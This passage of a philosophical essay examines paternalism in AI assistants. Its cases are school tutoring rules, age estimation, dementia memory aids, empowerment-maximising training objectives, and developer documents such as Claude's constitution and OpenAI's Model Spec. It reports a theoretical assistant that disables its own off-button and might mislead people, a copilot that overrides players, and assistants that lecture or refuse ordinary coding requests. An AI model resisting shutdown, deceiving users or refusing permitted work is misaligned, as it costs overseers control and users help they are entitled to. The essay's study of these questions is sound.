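Neither argument for required practice supports refusing him the example. The adults responsible for him chose it, so his immaturity is no reason to withhold it, and he needs it to practise. In Nussbaum's terms, taking it away reduces his combined capability now and probably slows the growth of his internal capability. Psychologists have also found that beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from attempting problems unaided, so other pupils in the class may benefit too.

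Tracking pupils' requests creates another problem. If the boy clicks a button to see his example, the product should count that as letting the machine think for him and report it. A pupil with dyslexia who accepts long word predictions would look just as lazy in the teacher's report.

The Department for Education probably doesn't intend this result. Its guidance gives reviewing prior knowledge only as an example of a permitted exception, so there is room for others, and English schools must by law make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils whatever the guidance says. The department also wants companies in its tutoring programme to show that pupils with different needs can use their products. In the guidance's security section, it asks for settings that give different users different permissions. A supplier could use these settings to let a teacher switch on worked examples for the boy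 and leave them out of his report, but a supplier that reads only the cognitive development section might not think of it.

### California's break reminders

California regulates young people's use of chatbots less strictly, but its rules are legally binding. Its Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to *companion chatbots*, AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human, at least every three hours of continuous use. People harmed by a violation can sue.

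California's reminder is a nudge. A boy who gets it at midnight can ignore it and carry on until three, when he gets another. In an English classroom, a product that follows the standards would eventually lock him out, so the English limit is a restriction, though it is only guidance.

The reminder also differs from the rule on answers in that it is meant to protect the boy from losing track of time or mistaking a program for a friend, and doesn't require him to practise anything. The case for it depends mainly on the judgment argument. If he is mature enough to keep track of time and knows he is talking to a program, he hardly needs the reminder, but one message every three hours is a small inconvenience for the sake of those who do.

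### Guessing who is a child

A school knows its pupils' ages, but the company behind a general-purpose assistant often has only a date of birth that the user could have made up. California's duty applies when the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to check ages too carefully. But concern about harm to teenagers has pushed large companies towards estimating users' ages.

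In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system in ChatGPT that estimates whether a user is under 18. It uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when she is active and her patterns of use. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for under-18s. An adult who is given these protections by mistake can remove them by proving her age, for instance with a selfie sent through an outside verification company. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its Claude app, and said in December 2025 that it disables accounts it has confirmed belong to minors. An adult whose account was disabled by mistake would lose the whole service until she got the error corrected.

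Errors are unavoidable because adults and teenagers ask about many of the same things. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18. A system that correctly identifies 90 of the teenagers and misclassifies only 5 percent of the adults would put 45 adults in the teenage version, where they would make up a third of the users. A more cautious system would catch more teenagers but also misclassify more adults. Companies can't assume they have stopped treating teenagers as adults either, as suggested by Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT, in which adult accounts stayed unrestricted even after a user claimed to be 13.

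The argument from immature judgment never applied to an adult mistaken for a child, so it can't justify restricting her for her own good. The company can still use Mill's reasoning to defend a brief age check, as a way of finding out whether she can choose for herself. That defence is good if she can prove her age in a minute. It is much weaker if she has no suitable document or camera, or doesn't want to send an image of her face to a company she has never heard of, because she then stays under a child's restrictions indefinitely.

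## Assistants for adults with dementia or intellectual disability

The argument from immature judgment doesn't apply to adults, but some adults also have trouble making certain decisions. Dementia, a brain injury or an intellectual disability can make it hard to follow an explanation or keep it in mind. Soft paternalism might therefore justify more interference with these adults than with the evening student, but people can easily take this too far. In *A balancing act*, a study of alert systems for missing people, a woman with dementia says she has too often seen people like her "treated like they no longer have any brains".

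Suppose a man of 74 with early dementia sees his neighbour coming up the path and asks the assistant on his phone what she is called. The assistant has her name, Ruth, on record, but his daughter has set it to give hints so that he exercises his memory. It tells him that she has a spaniel and used to be a nurse, then that her name begins with R, and by then she is at the door.

### Assistants that prompt and assistants that tell

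Some existing products work much like this. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people with cognitive impairment, and the doctors or relatives of 14 others, about AI systems they used for health questions, memory training, reminders and companionship. One woman said her app never answered immediately but first asked whether she had eaten and when. When a man couldn't find his medicine, his app asked him to think about whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he slowly worked out where the medicine was.

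All participants gave written consent to the research, and carers also consented for people with limited capacity. Consent to the apps' behaviour is much less clear. One woman used hers because her doctor told her people need to use their brains. Another said her son had configured some of the settings and checked what could be turned on. A man who tried to change a reminder's time found that the app required a second person's face before he could do so.

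The woman whose doctor had recommended the app seemed to accept the reason. But almost everyone with mild impairment, and many people with moderate impairment, complained that these systems restricted or burdened them in some way. The man with the reminder said the app kept asking questions when he was tired, and that "this kind of care makes me suffocate". Another man objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself.

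Carers gave most of the accounts of people with severe impairment, and these accounts rarely included complaints. "She just does whatever she's told", one carer said. That could mean the woman was content, that her carer dealt with the difficult steps, or that she could no longer say what bothered her. A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry at getting so little information, but that it was now "just right for me". This looks like an adaptive preference, but his needs have also changed, and shorter answers may suit him better.

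*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that simply gives users the details they have forgotten, such as a name. It records conversations with the speakers' consent, answers short questions from those records and shows which conversation each answer came from. If it has no relevant record, it is supposed to say so. The developers call it "assistive, not therapeutic". They start from the observation that people with early memory loss forget recent conversations well before they lose the ability to act on a detail that someone supplies. A man who has forgotten Ruth's name, for example, can still greet her and ask about her dog once the assistant tells him who she is.

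In Nussbaum's terms, REMORA aims to expand combined capabilities, while the daughter's setting aims to maintain an internal one. There is little evidence yet on how well REMORA does this. Ten people with memory difficulties tried it and found short answers easier to use, but Jawaid and colleagues haven't measured how often its answers are right. REMORA would also have to record Ruth, and 46 of the 50 people they surveyed were at least slightly worried about the privacy of such a system.

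### Whether hints help him remember

Naming someone takes three steps: recognising the face, knowing who the person is, and retrieving the name. Badalova, Stott and Leff (2026), in *Proper name anomia in people with Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed 22 studies and estimated how often each step fails. After subtracting the errors that healthy people of the same age make, they found average failure rates of 19 percent for recognising the face, 30 percent for knowing who the person is, and 40 percent for retrieving the name.

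The treatments that work are for people who know who someone is but can't retrieve the name. If the man no longer knows who Ruth is, the hints about the spaniel and the letter R give him a puzzle he can't solve. If he knows her and her name is on the tip of his tongue, its first sound is likely to help him more than a fact about her, so the assistant should have given the letter R before mentioning the spaniel.

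People with Alzheimer's can relearn names by practising. The best-supported method is *spaced retrieval*, in which a person recalls the name after longer and longer gaps. In one trial, 12 people practised names from photographs for three weeks. Those who used spaced retrieval remembered the names better, and were better at naming the person in real life, than those on a more even schedule. In another study, 12 people practised the names of people they knew and kept some of their gains for a year, but only half responded well to the treatment.

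In all these studies, people practised chosen names in planned sessions. None tested an assistant that withheld a name when somebody needed it. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a review of chatbots and robots, recommends using them alongside a therapist, who can choose suitable clients and adjust the difficulty. In an example session from *LETGAMES* (2026), a memory game run by language models, the player gets a hint after hesitating over a name or getting it wrong, but doesn't need the name to speak to a real neighbour.

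The assistant could therefore say "Ruth" now and offer to practise her name after lunch. *Algorithmic Spaced Retrieval Enhances Long-Term Memory in Alzheimer Disease* describes an app that schedules this kind of practice. Claassen's argument from training may still give the daughter a reason to want her father to practise, but not to make him do it on the doorstep. Practice also benefits him for less time than it benefits the evening student, because he may eventually forget the name anyway as his dementia progresses. He therefore has more reason than the student does to care how much a lesson burdens him today.

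### Capacity for one decision at one time

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. According to Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test in English law is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The man may be able to choose whether the assistant gives him hints or names, but not to judge an offer for his house. He may also be able to make a decision in the morning that he can't make at night.

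Under the Act, someone who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide. So his forgetting Ruth's name is very weak evidence that he can't choose how the assistant should help him with it.

A service provider quoted in *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App* says that capacity is "not an on/off button" and that a person with dementia may be happy with an arrangement one day and object to it the next. A setting that a user accepted in March therefore needs checking again in June, even if the user's condition hasn't changed.

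The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, begins with five principles. They were written with human carers and professionals in mind, but they also give the daughter a reasonable guide to the settings:

- *Presumption of capacity.* She must assume that her father can decide unless someone establishes that he can't.
- *Support first.* She can't treat him as unable to decide until she has taken all practicable steps to help him. She could show him both settings on a quiet morning.
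- *Unwise decisions.* Preferring to be told the name doesn't show that he lacks capacity, even if hints would be better for his memory.
- *Best interests.* If he does lack capacity, whatever she decides for him must be in his best interests.
- *Less restriction.* Before acting, she must consider whether she could achieve her purpose as well in a way that restricts him less. Practising after lunch would probably do that.

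Best interests include more than health. According to Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the decision should take account of the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, along with the views of people close to him. The man's irritation at the hints and his past love of crosswords both count.

Derbyshire County Council's *Mental capacity* says that the person responsible for a decision, who may be a relative, should usually also assess capacity. The daughter could therefore be the right person to judge whether her father can choose his own settings, even though she has already chosen them for him.

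### Support without a substitute

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees equal recognition before the law. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interprets the article as ruling out much of what the English Act permits. The Committee holds that an impairment must never be grounds for denying someone *legal capacity*, the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises.

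The Committee rejects *substitute decision-making*, in which someone else decides in the person's place. A 2018 correction to its *General comment No. 1 (2014)* makes clear that this includes systems that remove legal capacity for just a single decision. The Committee's objection therefore covers English law, which removes capacity only one decision at a time. The Committee wants states to provide *supported decision-making*, in which helpers explain the options and interpret what the person wants, but the person still decides. If helpers can't find out what he wants even after a serious effort, they should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than on his best interests.

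The Committee has kept this position. In 2025 it advised North Korea to abolish guardianship and adopt supported decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). But the position leaves some difficult questions open, such as what to do when a person's wishes conflict with each other or a relative is pressuring him.

Software can provide this kind of support. *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) describes "It's my life!", a digital assistant that helps adults with Down's syndrome plan their lives. Users made richer plans, worried less, had higher self-esteem and felt more self-determined, especially in their relationships. Most of these results concern how users felt, so they don't show whether parents or staff respected the plans. But the assistant at least starts by asking the user what she wants, unlike the hints,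 which are based on what the man's daughter wants.

### Nussbaum and Begon on the man at the door

Nussbaum (2003) counts justice for people with disabilities among the urgent problems that expose weaknesses in social-contract theories, which derive principles of justice from an imagined agreement. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), she argues that people with cognitive disabilities are equal citizens and that the law must give them equal access to education, for instance, even if this is expensive and requires teaching them very differently.

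Nussbaum uses the same list of capabilities for people with cognitive disabilities as for everyone else. Where a person can't make a choice, even with help, she would let a guardian make it for them, including when voting. She sees guardianship as a way to secure the person's rights, while the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities sees it as a way of taking those rights away.

Begon worries that Nussbaum's theory doesn't suit people with atypical needs and preferences. If a capability is the opportunity to function in a specified way, someone who can't function in that way looks deprived, however well she manages by other means. Begon therefore asks whether people control the relevant part of their lives. On this view, the man needs control over his dealings with his neighbours, and he has it if he can greet Ruth by name, whether he remembers her name or gets it from his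 phone. His wish to be told the name doesn't suggest that his judgment is faulty.

As long as he can decide, all these approaches support giving him the name when he asks for it. Neither philosopher discusses an assistant like his, but their theories suggest different answers if he can no longer choose between the settings:

| Approach | What should guide other people | Whether his daughter may choose hints |
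|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act | His best interests, including his wishes | Yes, if they benefit him and nothing less restrictive would do as well |
| Article 12, as the UN committee reads it | The best interpretation of his will and preferences | Only if he would want them |
| Nussbaum | The central capabilities, with a guardian choosing where he can't | Possibly, if they help him to keep thinking and seeing people |
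| Begon | His control over his own life, by whatever means suit him | Probably not, if being told gives him more control |

The disagreement would matter more if he stopped wanting to see his neighbours at all. Affiliation is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, and she sometimes allows others to promote actual functioning, not just the capability for it, so a guardian might arrange visits. Begon would be less ready to assume that a man who prefers to be alone is missing something.

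### Judging capacity from a conversation

Soft paternalism requires an assistant to determine whether the user's choice is voluntary. A question like "What's her name?" gives almost no evidence of that. Researchers are training systems to find signs of impairment in what people say. *Cog-TiPRO* (2025) uses a language model to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people by their commands to a voice assistant. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a four-legged robot with a tablet that can summarise a patient's cognitive state for carers, according to the stage of the disease.

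Even if such systems were perfectly accurate, they wouldn't show whether the man can choose between a hint and a name. Smaili and colleagues describe their summaries as non-diagnostic, and even a diagnosis wouldn't settle this, because many people with dementia can make that choice. Hesitation is a poor sign too, since he may just be tired or watching the path. Later in the disease, he may show what he wants mostly through facial expressions and gestures. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* notes that robots still have great difficulty detecting these, and an assistant that receives only text can't detect them at all.

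If the assistant wrongly decides that he can't choose, he is left standing in front of Ruth, unable to recall her name. Badalova and colleagues report that people with Alzheimer's find such lapses embarrassing and may withdraw from company because of them. The hints could then cause him to lose the contact with neighbours that his daughter presumably wants him to keep.

Wrongly assuming that a user has capacity does little harm when he only asks for a name. It could do a lot of harm if he asks the assistant to send £4,000 to a caller who claims to be from his bank. The assistant can therefore tell him the name without assessing his capacity, but it has to consider his capacity before sending the money. A few lines of conversation are a poor basis for that judgment, so the safer course is to pause the payment and contact someone he has chosen in advance.

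Giving hints instead of answers can be dangerous. Suppose a man with dementia asks whether he has taken his tablet, and the assistant encourages him to think back over his morning. If he wrongly concludes that he hasn't, he may take a second dose. Because he is losing his memory, a reliable record of his doses would protect him better than practice at recalling them.

Meng and colleagues suggest that assistants could adjust to signs such as slow replies or confusion, with advice from clinicians. They also suggest letting users say which decisions they consider their own. I think the second proposal is safer, at least in mild dementia, because slow replies may be normal for a person who can still say what they want.

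### When the setting serves the carer

The daughter may want hints because she has read that mental exercise is good for her father. She may also be tired of his phoning her to ask for names, or find it reassuring when he gets one right. All these reasons are understandable, but only the first is about his good. If she chose the setting mainly for her own peace of mind, it wouldn't be paternalistic under Gerald Dworkin's definition. The assistant receives the same instruction in each case, so it can't tell which reason she has.

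Carers need help, and *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for those who can't tell whether someone who acknowledged a reminder actually did the task. If a daughter knew that her father had missed his tablets, she could help him. A daily count of the hints he needed would show her how he was declining, but it might not help him.

Users and carers don't always want the same thing. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, showed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany comic strips about three devices, including a GPS bracelet and a system that helps people dress. Both groups thought such technology could make people more independent, but the interviewees also feared it would invade privacy and patronise users. In interviews by Meng and colleagues, people with mild impairment cared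 most about their own judgment and dignity, while carers cared most about controlling risk. If an app won't move a reminder until it recognises a relative's face, the carer has the final say in every such disagreement.

Carers' satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant is good for its user. Meng and colleagues warn that a design may look better in carers' evaluations the more it suppresses people's participation.

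The daughter knows her father far better than any developer does, so she is a good person to help him choose, as long as he can overrule her by saying "just tell me". If he later becomes unable to choose, she can still watch how he responds to hints. They may suit him if he enjoys guessing, but she should switch them off if he puts the phone away and stops answering the door.

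## An assistant trained to keep its user's options open

Some researchers want to train assistants by rewarding them for increasing what a person can bring about, whatever the person then does with it. Unlike the daughter's decision to switch on the hints for her father, this objective doesn't depend on a view of what is good for the user. It is the nearest technical counterpart to Carter's fourth account in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, which values freedom regardless of its use.

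### Counting what a person can bring about

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible *mutual information* between the sequences of actions a person could take and the state that results:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is her present situation, $A$ is her sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, $S'$ is the state at the end, and $p(a)$ is the probability that she chooses a given sequence. Mutual information is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the end state, measured in bits. Because the formula takes the maximum over $p(a)$, the measure reflects what she could do rather than what she usually does.

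If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the user can reach. Four reachable states give 2 bits and eight give 3. A passenger whose bus may stop at any of eight stations, whichever button she presses, has no empowerment, because nothing she does affects where she ends up.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, rewarded an assistant for raising a person's empowerment. In their first simulation, blocks on a board trapped a person who wanted to reach a certain square. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. A rival assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

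When the rival assistant had only two candidate squares, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, and in fewer steps than with the empowerment assistant. But when the person started in the middle of the board and every square was a candidate, the rival assistant's success rate fell to 50 percent. Sometimes it put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person waited beside the block until time ran out, giving no further clue. With the empowerment assistant, the person reached the goal every time.

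Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They had a software copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues rewarded the copilot according to how widely the craft's final positions varied in ten random simulations. This taught it to steady the craft. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent with a copilot trained without this reward.

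The result depended on the reward's weight. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which Du and colleagues attribute to an excessive emphasis on stability. The player's only aim was to land, but a hovering craft also has more destinations within reach than one on the ground.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

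To find those places, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how likely the next stretch of text was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. This method requires no ratings from users, but it is only a rough stand-in for empowerment because it measures how predictable the programmer's next words are rather than what she can do later.

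In a simulation with 554 competition problems, another language model played the programmer. It solved more than twice as many problems with the smallest Empower assistant as with the best of the alternatives, which included an assistant that always wrote ten tokens (short pieces of text). Eighteen people then compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens at a time, and 14 said they would rather use Empower.

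| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These results show what people liked and kept, not whether they became better programmers, and real software differs a good deal from competition problems. Still, the approach compares well with Cursor's reply to janswist. An assistant trained this way might have written the routine parts of his skid-mark code without lecturing him, and left him to choose how the car skidded. If he had wanted the assistant to choose that too, it would have stopped too soon.

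### Measuring power by attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure a person's power by the goals she can attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define it as

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $C_g$ is her chance of attaining goal $g$ if she pursues it, reduced for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, which favours reliable options. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, each has a chance of one half. The sum is $4 \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$, so she has 0 bits.

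The experimental evidence comes from an earlier version of the work. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a simulated robot to increase the power of a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment involved one robot and one person on a small grid, so it is only a proof of concept.

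The rest is theoretical, and some of its predictions are less neutral than the objective sounds. The assistant would limit a person's options if having more would make her choose badly. In Heitzig and Potham's model, with $\zeta = 2$ and a moderately careful chooser, the best menu has about six items, and leaving out a seventh for her own good is mildly paternalistic. Heitzig and Potham also concede that the assistant might mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them attain more goals.

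The measure doesn't distinguish what a person can do alone from what she can do with the assistant's help. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant to teach useful skills, but it has little reason to teach the evening student to write if it will always be there to write for her. They suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people. The student's own skill would then have some value as insurance, and that value would depend on the chance the designer chose.

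Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that served one of two people on a small grid. When they trained it to maximise that user's empowerment, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Someone who opposes paternalism could still accept limits on the user for the bystander's sake.

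### Closing an option for good

Suppose a woman can spend a free evening in four ways: reading, seeing a friend, going to bed early or scrolling through a social network. With four outcomes in reach, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. She wants to delete her social network account permanently, which would leave her with three outcomes and $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits. An assistant that only maximised her empowerment would leave the account open against her wishes, because deleting it would reduce her empowerment by about 0.42 bits.

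Ellis and colleagues start from a variant, *effective empowerment*, which is calculated from how the person actually behaves instead of from the maximum. This can reverse the result. If she scrolls on 70 percent of evenings and does each of the other three activities on 10 percent, her effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits. If she deleted the account and divided her evenings equally among the other three, it would rise to about 1.58 bits, so the assistant would have a reason to help her delete it. But the calculation would be the same if she spent 70 percent of her evenings writing a novel, so in that case the assistant would have a reason to delete the novel.

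A vow is a harder case for such an assistant, because people make vows in order to close options. Two people who promise to stay together until they find something better keep more options open than a couple who marry for life, but they haven't promised much.

Committing to a career closes some options and opens others. A medical student gives up most other jobs for several years, but can later perform operations that someone who stayed undecided can't. Whether this counts as a gain depends on how far ahead the designer chooses to measure options. Yang and colleagues, for example, looked three steps ahead.

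All three are cases of voluntary surrender, one of Claassen's grounds for requiring functionings. Nussbaum is reluctant to let people surrender major capabilities, but she could let the woman delete her account. The empowerment objective can be stricter, because it counts against any permanent loss, however small, unless new options make up for it. But it could also allow someone to lose the right to vote in exchange for enough new options, a trade Nussbaum would not accept.

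### Which differences count

The size of the woman's loss depends on how finely someone describes her evenings, even though her life is the same under each description. If she has five friends and seeing each one counts as a separate outcome, she starts with eight options, and deleting the account reduces her options by only 0.19 bits.

A more serious problem is that the number of options doesn't show how much a choice matters. A phone with 1,024 background colours offers 10 bits of choice, while deciding whether to have a child offers 1. Anyone who thinks the decision about the child matters more is relying on a separate judgment about which differences matter in a life. Empower has a small version of the same problem. A programmer's choice of variable name may look important because it is hard to predict, even if the program would run identically under any other name.

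Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, which could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. One of their remedies is to treat every state in the system's model of the world as a possible goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But somebody, or some training process, still determines what counts as a separate state, and Heitzig and Potham name the model's level of detail as a possible source of error.

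They object to London and Heidari's approach partly because a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. But choosing the states involves much of the same difficulty. Nussbaum's critics can at least read her list and argue with it, whereas few users would ever see how a model divides their lives into states.

### Letting her delete the account

A designer could give trivial options less weight, but a designer who sets those weights is deciding what matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting possible goals by the system's changing beliefs about what the person wants. Losing the option to scroll would then count for little. But the assistant would again be guessing her goals, as Du and colleagues' rival assistant did when it put a block on the square the person was trying to reach.

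Another reply is that the power to commit is itself an option. "Account deleted for good" is an outcome the woman can bring about, so an assistant that blocked it would take an option from her. Counting it gives her five options, or 2.32 bits. Deleting the account still leaves her with 1.58 bits, so she appears to lose more than she did when deletion wasn't counted, and her score is highest if she always can delete the account but never does.

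Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would eventually carry out an irreversible command, because otherwise the person could never achieve the command's goal. It might ask for confirmation first. In their example of someone who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, it asks once. Asking once is as easy to defend as stopping Mill's man at the bridge. But the assistant in this example has committed in advance to obeying a confirmed order, and it gives no weight to the person's power in later periods.

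The result is different for a button that destroys the assistant. Later periods count here, and pressing the button would permanently deprive the person of the assistant's help. For most settings of the model, the assistant disables the button, leaving it working only if the person is very unlikely to press it. Such an assistant might let the woman close her account with it only as long as she didn't want to. The same reasoning would lead the assistant to withhold the means of self-harm from someone likely to use them, which is easier to accept.

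The most promising reply is that the assistant should follow explicit instructions and use the objective only where the user hasn't said what she wants. The order of priority matters because Heitzig and Potham also mention an assistant that helps its user only if people's total power doesn't fall in the long run, and that condition could still block the deletion. If her instructions come first, the assistant can check that she knows the deletion is permanent and then delete the account. It could still offer to save her photographs beforehand, which would keep open an option she never asked to close.

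## Developers' written accounts of what is good for users

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written documents in ordinary English that describe how their assistants should treat people. These documents are public, unlike the inner workings of an empowerment objective. Both companies use them to shape their models, so a sentence about dependence in one of them can affect a great many conversations.

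### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' autonomy, meaning their right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and to care about their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

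The two aims can conflict when a user relies on Claude for something she could learn to do herself. Anthropic's test is whether she would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Its example, which is close to janswist's case, is that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic makes exceptions for people who have said they want to improve and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest.

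Under the first exception, Claude would give the evening student a lesson if she had asked for one. The second is much wider, because a model that treats writing practice as good for everybody could apply it to almost any request for an essay. Anthropic also wants Claude to favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". That passage is about beliefs rather than products, but it could still apply to an essay on the causes of a war, which would contain many beliefs.

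Anthropic's long list of faults for Claude to avoid includes lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, doubting their ability to make informed decisions, and asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Users can also switch off some default behaviours. For example, someone who only wants to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

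Another rule, from Anthropic, is that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. This rule would have helped janswist more than any of the others, but Anthropic published it ten months after he was refused help.

The constitution gives users less protection when their employer sets up the assistant. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their users, and Claude should generally comply if there could be a legitimate business reason. An employer who wanted staff to practise could presumably tell Claude to give them hints instead of finished reports. Claude would still have to tell staff that it couldn't provide the reports.

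OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first released in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the original default behaviours, including being as helpful as possible "without overstepping" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". An assistant that followed the second default could offer the evening student a lesson, but it couldn't argue that she ought to want one.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later edition of the Spec as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm and abuse. It also says AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Neither aim requires an assistant to build anyone's skills. But OpenAI has since taken more interest in what is good for users. In October 2025 it issued guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues,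 2026) reports that a December update told the model to "love humanity, be curious, be warm".

OpenAI and Anthropic both now want their models to respect users' choices and to discourage some kinds of dependence. OpenAI's early defaults mostly limited the assistant's influence over the user. Anthropic starts by asking Claude to care about the user's deeper interests, then warns it against paternalism. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgment, since Claude has to guess what each user would endorse.

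### Scoring support for human agency

Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an outside test published four months before the constitution, scores assistants on six kinds of behaviour related to human agency, including encouraging learning and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Language models write the users' queries, check that they are suitable, and grade the replies.

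The assistants showed low to moderate support for users' agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models, and models with more training in following instructions, didn't consistently do better.

The researchers worry that people who delegate more tasks and decisions to AI may lose control of their futures. If so, an assistant supports agency by returning some of the thinking to the user. But people also exercise agency by delegating, as the evening student does when she hands over her essay to spend the evening with her children. Encouraging her to learn supports her agency if she wants to learn, but otherwise disregards it. The test's users are simulated, so nobody can ask them whether a reply served their purposes, and the scores measure only how closely assistants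 match the researchers' idea of agency.

The weak result on value manipulation is a reason not to combine the six scores. A model trained to maximise the total could raise it by encouraging more learning, even if it also pushed its own values harder.

### An assistant built on Nussbaum's list

Anthropic doesn't give Claude a list of capabilities to promote. Instead, it asks Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life. Anthropic takes this wisdom to condemn flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation, and to value honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth. Suppose a developer wanted something more definite and adopted Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. Even if its assistant only made offers, and always did what the user asked, it would suit some people badly:

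| Capability | What the assistant might do | Whom it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Suggest a local club to a user who mentions spending every evening alone | A hermit who has chosen solitude |
| Practical reason | Answer a question about marriage by asking what the user herself wants from life | A member of a community that prizes obedience, who asked what its elders teach |
| Play | Propose an evening off to a user who works until midnight | A composer who would rather work than do anything else |

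Nussbaum does not object to the hermit's choice, because he has the capability for affiliation as long as he could return to other people. A government can secure that capability without his noticing, by protecting freedom of assembly. But an assistant can promote his opportunities for friendship only by mentioning them to him, and he may have become a hermit partly to avoid such suggestions.

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that people have countless capabilities, and that theorists can't tell which ones matter without an account of what makes a human life good. On this view, a theorist who includes play but not whistling upside down is already relying on such an account. Arneson is sympathetic to perfectionism, so he would rather theorists defended the account openly than gave it up. The political theorist Eric Nelson considers this reliance a serious problem for capability theorists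 who also want the state to be neutral between conceptions of the good, because he doubts that they can choose valuable capabilities and remain neutral.

Nussbaum says that she developed her list through years of discussion with people from many cultures. Alison Jaggar objects that Nussbaum still decides whose views are well informed and what the final version contains. The same objection applies to developers. Anthropic took advice from outside reviewers on its constitution, then decided the final text itself.

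Begon's objection is closest to the hermit's. She argues that an opportunity can demean people who don't want it, even if nobody makes them take it. If every decent life must include the opportunity for some functioning, people who have no use for that functioning learn that others regard their way of life as deficient. Begon understands capabilities as control over areas of life, so on her account the hermit lacks nothing if he can turn visitors away and invite them when he likes. An assistant that followed this account would help him do either and wouldn't treat his empty calendar as a sign that something is wrong.

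Begon's view still requires somebody to choose the areas of life that matter. It also does little to help an assistant tell the hermit from a widow who has stopped expecting anyone to call, since both may say they are content alone. An assistant could reasonably ask each once whether they would like more company, and then believe the answer.

### Whether a company can use Nussbaum's defence

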